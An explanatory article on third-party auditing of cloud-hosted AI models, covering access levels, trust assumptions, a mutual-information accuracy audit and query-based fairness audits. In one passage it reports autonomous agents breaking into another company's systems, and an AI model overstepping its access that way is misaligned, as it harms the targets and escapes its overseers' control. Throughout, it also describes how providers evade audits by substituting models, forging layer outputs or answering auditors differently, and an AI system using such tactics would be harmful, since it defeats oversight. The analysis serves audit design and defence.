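# Third-party audits of cloud-hosted AI models: who verifies, what access they need, and whom everyone must trust

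## What an audit of a cloud-hosted model checks, and who takes part

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider sells access over the internet to models that run on servers it owns or rents. A customer sends the model an input, such as a medical image or a question, and receives an answer. Customers never get a copy of the model, so they have little means of checking which model produced an answer or how often such answers are right. One remedy is a third-party audit, in which someone other than the provider and the customer examines the service and reports on it.

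The value of such a report depends on who examines the model, what access they get, and what trust assumptions they make. Trust assumptions must be true for the result to hold, but the audit does not test them. For example, an auditor who measures a model's accuracy usually assumes that customers get the model that was tested.

### How a model is sold as a service

*Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which a company with data but little computing power uploads the data to a provider. The provider trains a model, tells the company how well it initially performed, and puts it online. New inputs then reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Providers also sell pre-trained models, for which the customer supplies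 only the inputs. The model returns a short output, such as a label, a score or a passage of text.

The customer does not see the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its answers), its architecture or, for a ready-made model, its training data, and cannot tell whether the model ran at all. Zhu and colleagues list several ways to exploit this. A provider can return random answers or answers written by people, run a smaller model to save on computing, cut the training short, or advertise an accuracy that the model never reached. The customer may not notice, since it rarely has the right answers to compare with.

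Sometimes one company develops the model and another runs it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other firms' models through its Bedrock service. The developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS operates. According to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, the developer cannot enter those accounts or see the logs or customers' prompts. AWS is then both host and provider, and the developer cannot inspect from the inside what AWS serves under the developer's name. AWS itself may see custom
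 data. For Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive them.

### The parties and their secrets

The provider or developer keeps the weights, the training data and especially the training procedure secret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Providers also worry about tampering. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, manipulation and stolen login credentials among the risks of giving evaluators access. The customer wants to keep its inputs secret, which may be patients' scans or applicants'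 CVs. The cloud host has to protect the provider's and the customer's secrets, along with the layout of its own machines.

Auditors also have to keep their test questions secret. A developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The regulator, which may order an audit or rely on one, mostly holds other people's secrets, and the law limits what it may ask for. For example, California's consumer privacy act does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

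### Five claims an audit may test

The most familiar claim is that the model performs as advertised. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, according to a 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Random guessing would average about 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers. The FTC later finalized an order that bars Workado from advertising accuracy without reliable evidence.

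Some figures are much harder to check. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, claimed a rate of critical "hallucinations" (invented statements) below 0.001%. The Texas attorney general's office called the company's figures likely inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an auditor would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without finding a critical error.

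A second claim is that the model is the one advertised. Model substitution means serving customers a different model from the one the provider advertised or an auditor examined. For example, a customer might pay for a language model with 405 billion parameters and get one with 70 billion. Whether the model is the one advertised is a separate question from how well it performs. Zhu and colleagues observe that cryptographic methods can tie an answer to an agreed model without showing whether that model is any good. An accuracy test could miss a substitution, because a cheap substitute may do well on it.

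An audit may also test whether the model has a property that the customer wants or the law requires, such as fairness. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The audit must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. One common measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x and A is the person's group. If a tool recommends 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the gap is 0.10. A gap of zero does not show that the tool is accurate, since picking people at random would also produce it.

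The claim that a model is safe enough is looser, because someone has to decide what is enough. Evaluators test whether a model could help a person build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction. It also distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. Checking safety requires a good deal of evaluation, and finding no problems is weak evidence of safety unless the search was thorough.

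Finally, an audit can check a company's claim that it follows its own rules. A developer may promise to test every model before release, or a host may promise not to pass prompts to the developer. To check whether they keep such promises, auditors need records, system logs and interviews with staff, because querying the model can't show this. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole.

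All five claims can go out of date because providers change models and the software around them all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Four things an auditor might see

To check claims about the service itself, an auditor could ask to see the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model or the trained model. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, considers each and finds that only the trained model allows a definite answer about behaviour.

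An auditor can learn from training data that a developer was careless or had few examples from some group of people, but cannot tell from it whether a hiring tool discriminates, because the same data can produce tools that do and tools that don't. The training procedure includes the objective, which is the quantity the developer trained the system to maximise. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave "reactions" such as the angry face five times the weight of a "like" in one of the objectives for its news feed. The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the objective early on might have questioned it, but could not have worked out from it what any given user would see.

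The untrained model is the structure without the weights, meaning its inputs, its outputs and how its parts connect. When the social network X published the structure of its recommendation system, readers learned that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows. Two models with the same structure can still behave quite differently if their weights differ.

Researchers call the underlying difficulty model multiplicity. Many different models fit the same data about equally well, and which one a developer ends up with depends on every choice along the way, down to the starting values of the weights. The first three kinds of access don't cover all of those choices. With the trained model, the auditor can test the outcome directly instead of predicting it. But the auditor can't tell from the trained model why the developers built it as they did, which matters in court because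 much of US law takes intent into account.

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits, which only query the model, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong for a hosted service, because the results describe only whatever answered the auditor, and the provider controls what that is. Even with an honest provider, testing the bare model may not show how the service behaves for customers, who use the model together with its instructions, filters and other software.

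### Three levels of access to the trained model

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer or some of the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes to produce the answer. White-box access is full access to the weights and internal computations. Cen and colleagues compare the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor with full access to someone who may also inspect every component.

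| Access | Tests it makes possible | What the provider risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Accuracy and fairness tests; trial-and-error searches for inputs that make the model fail | With enough queries, a copy that imitates the model |
| Grey-box | Also searches that use the probabilities as a guide | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| White-box | Also attacks calculated from the weights, study of internal mechanisms, and retraining to bring out hidden abilities | Theft of the weights themselves |

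Papers define these access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's own data) as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it at the grey-box level. Charnock and colleagues treat a language model's raw written reasoning as black-box material, while Hurel and colleagues place it one level higher. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone what an auditor could do. Casper and colleagues also describe a halfway arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

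Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit. The answer depends partly on the claim being checked, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. When the auditors estimated the fairness gap of simple classifiers, seeing more of the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of outputs, which auditors can see even with black-box access.

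Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect cheating, with a simulated developer that sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. On average, the score rose by 0.08 with access to the raw number behind the answer, by another 0.06 with the model's last internal layer, and by 0.05 with its first. The classifiers tested took only five numbers as input, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a commercial model. The reason for the effects probably does carry over. A well-chosen false answer looks like a true one, so the auditor needs something else to compare it with.

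### What it means to trust the third party

A trusted third party is an auditor whom the other parties assume to be honest, competent and discreet but have no way to check. Designers of auditing schemes often make this assumption with little discussion. In the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, for example, the auditor is "assumed to be trustworthy". *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) says that in many cases no third party has the trust of both providers and users. This problem has led to interest in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, and in enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter.

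"Trustworthy" covers several assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a classifier that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the provider advertises that it catches 95% of cases. The hospital cannot spare radiologists to re-read thousands of images, so the two sides agree on an auditor, who reports that the figure is right.

A dishonest auditor could send the hospital the same report without running the test. An honest but incompetent auditor might test the classifier on scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data, find 95%, and not realise that the figure means little for a hospital with older scanners and sicker patients. The FTC alleged a similar mismatch at Workado, whose detector used a model that its developer had trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing.

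The auditor also needs to be discreet. If patients' scans or the provider's weights leak, the audit's finding can still be true, but the hospital will withhold realistic test images next time and the provider will show the next auditor less. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Non-disclosure agreements and temporary accounts reduce the risk of leaks, but the parties still depend on the auditor's care.

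Honesty also doesn't make an auditor independent of the provider. An auditor that the provider pays and can replace has a reason to leave out the blurred images or to stop testing once the result looks good, and it can do either without writing a false sentence. Cen and Alur would call such an auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for one that the audited organisation did not hire. Brundage and colleagues allow companies to pay their auditors, but would require disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry.

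The remaining assumption is that the auditor saw the real system, which depends more on the provider than on the auditor. The provider could send the auditor's X-rays to a large, reliable model and the hospital's to one that is cheaper to run. Even an honest, expert, discreet and independent auditor would then certify a classifier that is not used on patients. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) includes this possibility in its mathematics, using one symbol for the model that users get and another for the model that the auditor gets. In its analysis, an unfair platform starts from its real answers and alters them until they could have come from a fair model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) likewise requires its design to prevent a provider from using one model with the auditor and another with clients.

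A provider can also openly withhold the real system. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved in the breach.

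## A trusted auditor who reads the model's internal signals

Customers rarely have correct answers to check a model against, so Zhu and colleagues propose that a trusted auditor estimate its accuracy from the outputs of its layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and answer. The auditor has grey-box access, seeing condensed layer outputs but not the weights. As a network learns, both its accuracy and the amount of information its layers keep about the input change. An auditor who has tracked both might later be able to infer the accuracy from the amount of information.

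### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For two quantities X and T that take separate values, it is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) · log₂[ p(x,t) / (p(x) · p(t)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the result is in bits. Suppose that half of all X-rays show a shadow, and that one unit inside the network is either on or off, with these probabilities:

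| | Unit on | Unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| No shadow | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If the unit were independent of shadows, every cell would hold 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.25) + 2 × 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the unit always matched the shadow and 0 if the two were independent.

Swapping the two columns leaves the mutual information at 0.28 because it measures the strength of an association but not its direction. A yes-or-no classifier that is always wrong therefore shares as much information with the truth as one that is always right. The auditor can't infer accuracy from this number alone, and first needs labelled examples to learn how the classifier's answers correspond to the truth.

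### Benchmarking and auditing

Benchmarking begins during training. The provider adds a little random noise after each layer and saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every pass through the training data. The auditor collects its own labelled test set and sends the provider only the inputs. The provider runs every checkpoint on these inputs and returns the answers, together with condensed outputs T₁, T₂ and so on from selected layers.

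For each checkpoint, the auditor calculates the accuracy and the mutual information between the inputs and each layer's output. It then fits a regression, a formula that predicts accuracy from the mutual-information values:

Â = W₂ · f(W₁I + b₁) + b₂

Here, I is the list of values for one checkpoint, Â is the predicted accuracy, the Ws and bs are numbers the auditor fits, and f is a fixed function. If f leaves its input unchanged, this is ordinary linear regression, which Zhu and colleagues consider enough for simple models. For the image classifiers, they use a small neural network. The half-trained checkpoints are useful because they give the auditor examples of bad models.

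In the auditing phase, the customer sends its inputs to the provider as usual and gets answers, while the provider stores the condensed layer outputs. The customer condenses its inputs and sends them to the auditor with the answers. The auditor fetches the layer outputs from the provider, calculates the mutual information and puts it into the formula. This works only for batches, because mutual information is a property of many samples taken together. Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 inputs when they measured the overhead, and they leave auditing with little data unsolved.

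The estimate depends on layer outputs that the provider supplies, so the auditor also checks that they are consistent with one another. In a real network, each layer works on the previous layer's output, so neighbouring outputs share a lot of information. A provider could make up each output separately and still give each one the right I(X;Tᵢ), but neighbouring outputs would then share too little. The auditor therefore also calculates I(Tᵢ;Tᵢ₊₁) for each neighbouring pair and compares these values with those recorded at the checkpoint whose accuracy is closest to the new estimate. The scheme converts the distance between the two lists of values into a confidence score, which is 1 for distances up to 0.3 and then falls linearly to 0 at 2.0.

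The paper's introduction also mentions I(T;Y), the mutual information between the layer outputs and the final answers. It would help tie the answers to the layers that supposedly produced them, but none of the paper's algorithms calculates it, and the results include no values for it.

### Compression and estimation

Calculating mutual information is much harder in a real network than in a two-by-two table. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) explain two of the difficulties in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*. First, the input fully determines a layer's output, which usually makes the mutual information infinite when the values are continuous. This is why Zhu and colleagues add noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in their experiments. Second, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a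 colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues therefore compress the data first, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the positions along those. They keep √d directions for an input of d dimensions, or about 55 for the small photograph. The provider computes the directions from its training data, and the auditor passes them to the customer, who compresses its inputs with a single matrix multiplication.

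The auditor estimates the mutual information between X and T using a method from *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger). For each of N samples, the auditor finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour using X and T together, then counts the samples within that distance using X alone (nₓ) and T alone (nₜ). The estimate is roughly the average of log₂[kN / (nₓ · nₜ)]. If X and T are unrelated, many samples that are close in one are far apart in the other, so both counts are large and the estimate is near zero.

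There are good reasons to doubt that the resulting numbers are true amounts of information. Butakov and colleagues compressed the data from their own test network to four dimensions, far fewer than 55, and prove that PCA can discard all the information that two quantities share. In tests on data with 500 dimensions, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found that the nearest-neighbour estimate did not approach the true value of 4 bits even when extrapolated to unlimited data. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate also has a ceiling that rises only with the logarithm of the sample size. The ceiling is about 9.8 bits with 5,000 samples and k = 5, and Zhu and colleagues report a value of 9.83 for a wrongly trained model, which is at that ceiling.

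Their other results also suggest that the estimates are unreliable. Several are slightly negative, but mutual information can't be negative. The classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes picks its label from the output of its last block of layers. If it uses the ten labels about equally often, that output must carry at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the image, but the reported estimate is 0.29.

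The numbers could still serve as a fingerprint, since the auditor makes the same calculation in both phases and only needs the same model to give the same result. But the theory behind the scheme then offers little support, so the case for it rests on its experiments. Zhu and colleagues present two theorems linking mutual information to accuracy. The first gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and the second assumes that accuracy lies close to a function of mutual information.

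### Results with honest and dishonest providers

Zhu and colleagues tested three ResNet image classifiers of increasing size on the photograph collections CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100. They also tested a six-layer transformer that sorts AG News articles by topic. In a first trial on CIFAR100, the mean squared error was 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The errors shrank towards zero as training neared its end.

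In the main experiments, the R² scores were 0.923 for CIFAR10, 0.949 for CIFAR100, 0.989 for ImageNet-100 and 0.994 for AG News. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. These scores probably overstate how well the method predicts accuracy. The researchers smoothed both the true and the estimated accuracy with a moving average before comparing them. The checkpoints also range from barely trained to fully trained, so a formula can score well by separating poor models from good ones. A hospital may need to distinguish 92% accuracy from 95%.

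The regression was also tested on the same models it was fitted to. The researchers split each test set in half, fitted the formula to all the checkpoints using one half, and tested it on those checkpoints using the other. This shows that the auditor can recognise a known checkpoint from fresh data of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about a model the auditor has never benchmarked.

The researchers simulated a dishonest provider in three ways: with forged layer outputs, with a model of the right design trained on the wrong data, and with a smaller model trained on the right data. The table gives some of the values for ResNet18, the smallest of the image classifiers, on CIFAR10.

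| Estimate, in bits | Benchmark | Honest service | Forged outputs | Wrong training data | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T₁) | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.30 | 4.64 |
| I(X;T₂) | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.90 | 2.01 |
| I(X;T₅) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| I(T₃;T₄) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 1.83 | 2.38 |
| I(T₄;T₅) | 2.66 | 2.66 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 1.50 |

The forged outputs match the benchmark on every I(X;Tᵢ), so they would have passed a check that used only the accuracy estimate, but the comparison between neighbouring layers exposed them. The accuracy estimate was also unreliable for the other two substitutes. Zhu and colleagues report a confidence of 1 for honest service and 0 for every kind of cheating, on all four datasets.

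One of those zeros doesn't follow from the printed values. For forged outputs on ImageNet-100, the distance from the benchmark is 1.83, which gives a confidence of about 0.1 under the formula. This hardly weakens the result, because honest service was never more than 0.1 from the benchmark and an auditor could set the cut-off much lower. But the comparison depends on honest service always being this steady, and the customer's data here came from the same test set as the auditor's.

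The experiments also don't show whether the method would work on a large language model, since the largest image classifier tested has only about 25 million parameters. Layer outputs can, however, identify much bigger models. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) tested such a check on language models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. On average it wrongly flagged an honest provider in 3.5% of queries, and it missed a substitute in fewer than 3%. The check doesn't estimate accuracy, and it too needs a third party, a platform that sets up the test for everyone.

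Most of the extra work in the mutual-information audit is in the benchmarking phase, when the provider must run every checkpoint on the auditor's data. The computing load grows with the square of the number of samples and linearly with the number of layers. After that, the customer only has to do the one matrix multiplication. The zero-knowledge system that Zhu and colleagues use for comparison takes about 20,000 seconds to prove a single answer. However, that proof covers one particular answer and needs no trusted auditor, while the audit gives a statistical judgement about a batch.

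### What the scheme checks and what it takes on trust

Zhu and colleagues assume the auditor is honest. The customer doesn't have the layer outputs, and the provider has neither the labels nor the fitted formula, so neither can repeat the calculation or easily expose a false report.

The customer must also trust the auditor to keep its data private. The auditor never handles the customer's raw inputs, but PCA only compresses them and does not encrypt them. The auditor stores the directions that the customer used, and can multiply the condensed data back into an approximate version of each scan. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the layer outputs also pose a privacy risk. They suggest running the audit inside an enclave or adding protective noise, but leave the design to others.

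An auditor of a language model might learn even more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that under standard conditions two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the states of a single layer. The algorithm tries each possible next word-piece until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next position. It needs the model's weights and the full state at every position, and the later method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also needs the weights. An auditor with white-box access could use either method and so would in effect hold the customers' text, but one who saw only condensed outputs could not use either directly.

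Zhu and colleagues also trust the provider to cooperate during training by adding the noise, saving the checkpoints, running the benchmark and supplying the PCA directions, although they treat it as a possible cheat once the service is running. They argue that the provider has a strong motive to cooperate, because it wants to advertise a trustworthy service, and that the auditor's labelled data would expose a badly trained model. The second argument holds only if the answers the auditor marks and the layer outputs it records come from the same model. The auditor doesn't run the model itself, and without I(T;Y) the scheme can't test this. The audit also doesn't work for a model whose developer kept no checkpoints.

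The assumption that live data resemble the benchmark data is probably the weakest. Suppose one kind of hazy scan means pneumonia in 90% of cases at the hospitals where the auditor collected its test set, but in only 60% at the customer's hospital, where another lung disease looks the same. The model labels all such scans pneumonia. The scans, layer outputs and mutual information are identical in both places, so no formula based on inputs and layer outputs could show that the model is right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other.

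Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs in all cases, even with perfect knowledge of the old data, unless one assumes something about how the data have changed. Estimates can still be useful when the changes are of a familiar kind. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared methods on image collections that differed from the training data, and the best method's estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. That method uses a second, general-purpose model as a reference, because a model's own outputs become a poor guide to its accuracy once the data change. The mutual-information audit can use only the model's own signals.

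Changed data could also make an honest provider look dishonest. If the hospital buys new scanners, the mutual-information values may drift away from every benchmark record, and the confidence score would drop just as it does for a forgery. Zhu and colleagues allow for some difference by comparing with the checkpoint of the closest accuracy instead of always using the final one. But this helps only if the model behaves on new data as one of its earlier versions did on old data, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

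The scheme only partly checks the remaining assumption, that the layer outputs came from the model that served the customer. Comparing neighbouring layers gives good evidence that the outputs came from one run of a network like the benchmarked one, but not that this run produced the customer's answers. The auditor asks for the layer outputs after the customer has requested an audit, so a provider could serve everyone from a cheap model and run the proper one only on inputs being audited. The auditor holds the customer's answers and could compare them with the layer outputs, but the published algorithms don't include that step.

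*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to methods that check a language model's internal states. These states show that the model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Adding I(T;Y) would only partly fix this, because its value would stay the same if a provider consistently exchanged one label for another, as with the swapped columns.

### Two earlier proposals

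*Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019), an IBM paper, considers a reseller that claims to pass customers' requests to a reputable supplier's model but may be using a cheaper one. In one of the paper's methods, the supplier trains its model to recognise messages hidden in ordinary-looking images. The customer mixes such images in with its normal requests, and a reseller that isn't using the supplier's model should fail to recognise the messages.

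Another method relies on seeds, the starting numbers that make a computer's random choices repeatable. The supplier publishes the seed, the customer starts its own copy of the model at the supplier with the same seed, and any difference between the two sets of answers counts as fraud. This is too strict for today's language models, because small rounding differences add up. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the same software, set to always pick the likeliest word, and got 80 different outputs. They keep the shared seed but allow for such differences. If the supplier can't offer seeds, Canim and colleagues suggest sending the supplier and the reseller the same labelled inputs and comparing their accuracy, which again requires correct answers.

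For models that customers can't run themselves, Canim and colleagues proposed replacing the single auditor with a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that pays out automatically when set conditions hold. Several independent parties, called oracles, would run the model and vote on how well the service performs. Customers would pay for the result in tokens, and oracles that voted with the majority would earn some. This arrangement still requires trust, because it assumes that the oracles do not collude and gives a "trusted gatekeeper" control over who can see the ledger. The payments also reward agreement, which is the same as accuracy only if most oracles actually test the model. The paper reports no experiments, so it is hard to say how well the scheme would have worked.

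*Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, Xu and Chen, 2023) is closer to the mutual-information audit, since its third-party inspector also reads the outputs of every layer. The inspector checks whether the data provider collected the training data that the customer paid for. For example, a customer might order a classifier trained on reviews of particular shops and have no way to see whether the training data included them.

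The inspector first trains a "shadow" model of the same design on its own data. Because it knows what went into the shadow model, it can learn how layer outputs differ between sources that were in the training data and those that were not. It then looks for the same pattern in the customer's model. Xu and colleagues tried this on a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, treating each film as a source. With 102 films, the inspector correctly judged whether a film had been in the training data up to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 374 films, the best result was 83%.

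They also claim up to "99.3% confidence" in inspecting how diverse and fair the training data are, which is misleading. The figure is a p-value of 0.993 from a test comparing the estimated distribution of a fairness measure with the true one. A p-value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, not that the estimate is 99.3% certain to be right. Random guessing scored 0.659 on the same test. With 374 films, the layer that had produced the 0.993 scored 0.013, low enough that a statistician would normally conclude the estimate was wrong, although some other layers still scored above 0.9.

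For their inspection, Xu and colleagues suspect the company that supplies the data but trust the company that trains the model, whereas Zhu and colleagues set out to catch a dishonest trainer. Xu and colleagues also assume that the inspector knows the model's design and can draw a random sample of all the sources that might have gone into the model. For fairness checks, they think only a government-authorised institution would have enough data to draw that sample.

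## Fairness audits that only send queries

Many auditors don't get layer outputs or training checkpoints from the provider. A regulator, a journalist or a group of customers may have only black-box access. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this is often enough to estimate how fairly a model treats two groups, as long as the provider answers the auditor the same way it answers everyone else.

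### Estimating the demographic parity gap

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the demographic parity gap of a lender's model and sends it 500 loan applications from men and 500 from women. The model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women, so the estimated gap is 0.10. A different 1,000 applications would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor also reports a margin of error. At 95% confidence it is

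1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = 1.96 × √[0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.50 × 0.50/500] ≈ 0.06,

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applications. The true gap therefore probably lies between 0.04 and 0.16.

That range may be too wide to tell whether the lender passes. Under the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law, the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. If the model approves 60% of men, it should approve at least 48% of women, so the largest acceptable gap is 0.12. The lender seems to pass, but the auditor can't rule out a failure.

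Halving the margin takes four times as many queries, and a margin of 0.01 would take about 19,000 applications per group. If the auditor sends the same number of queries but splits them unevenly, with 900 men and 100 women, the margin grows to 0.10.

An auditor can measure the gap in approval rates without knowing which applicants would have repaid a loan. This makes the gap easy to measure, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* points out that it also makes the gap the easiest fairness measure to manipulate. Some other measures compare approval rates only among applicants who would have repaid, so the auditor needs to know who they are.

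### Testing with the wrong people

The margin of error accounts only for chance, so it is valid only if the auditor's applications come from the same population as the lender's customers. Auditors often can't ensure this because providers keep customer data private. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite et al., 2025) proves that the resulting error can be as large as the statistical distance between the two populations, even when the provider answers honestly.

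The proof uses an artificial model, roughly like a lender's model that treats men and women alike except that it approves every man and no woman who applies for a business loan. If the lender's customers never apply for business loans, the true gap is zero. But if 10% of the auditor's test applications are for business loans, the auditor will find a gap of 0.10. An auditor who left out business loans could miss a real gap at another lender whose customers do apply for them.

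The problem also appears with real data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then measured the gap between the sexes using people from other states. The true gap in California was 0.01, but the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average, twice the margin of error in the lending example. More queries would not have reduced this error. With data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, the auditor would have reached the wrong verdict.

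However, some of that "error" reflects real differences between the states. If the company began selling its model in Utah, the Utah figure would be the relevant one. An auditor should therefore report the gap along with whose data it used.

In the P2NIA scheme, the provider supplies the data, so the auditor sends no queries. The auditor names the protected group and how many records it wants. The provider runs its model on its own records and disguises them, either by randomly changing some entries or by generating artificial records with similar statistical patterns. It gives the auditor the disguised records with the model's answers, and the auditor calculates the gap.

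Both ways of disguising the records provide differential privacy, which limits how much the released data can depend on any one person. A number, ε, sets the strength of the protection. When the provider randomly changes entries, a yes-or-no entry keeps its true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 75% at ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The paper's main comparisons use ε = 10, at which only about one such entry in 22,000 changes. The scheme is accurate in these comparisons, but it gives people very little privacy, and the estimates get worse as the protection gets stronger. The black-box auditor used for comparison is also a weak baseline, because it invents people by choosing each attribute at random, and a real auditor could do better.

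The scheme relies on the provider's honesty, because the provider chooses the records, runs the model and disguises the result. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, cites two proofs that a provider can easily select data that make an unfair model look fair and still pass a statistical test of whether the selection is typical. So the auditor can use its own data, which may not represent the customers, or the provider's data, which it can't check.

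### When the provider recognises the auditor

A representative test set doesn't help if the provider gives the auditor different answers than it gives other users. Regulators usually have to announce audits in advance, and some providers run a separate API for auditors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that the company then controls the channel the auditor uses to investigate it.

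Outside researchers have already found differences between what auditors and users see. TikTok's API for researchers left out some videos that were available on its website and greatly understated engagement with others. This may have been a mistake, but a case at Meta looks deliberate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

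A provider may need to change very few answers to hide a gap. Godinot and colleagues prove that the minimum number is the amount by which the gap exceeds the auditor's limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If the limit is 0.05, the lender with a gap of 0.10 would have to change at least 0.05 × 500 = 25 of its 1,000 answers.

### Checking the answers against known labels

An auditor may be able to detect altered answers if it already knows the right ones. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, the auditor collects labelled examples from independent sources and sends the inputs to the provider. It then checks whether the gap between groups is acceptable and whether the answers match the labels about as well as a competent model's would. Unaltered answers will include some mistakes, but a provider that changes answers to close the gap will usually add more mistakes.

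The auditor has to keep the labels secret. A provider who knows them, and knows how many errors the auditor will tolerate, can always find a set of answers that passes both checks. This rules out public datasets, which are the easiest to obtain.

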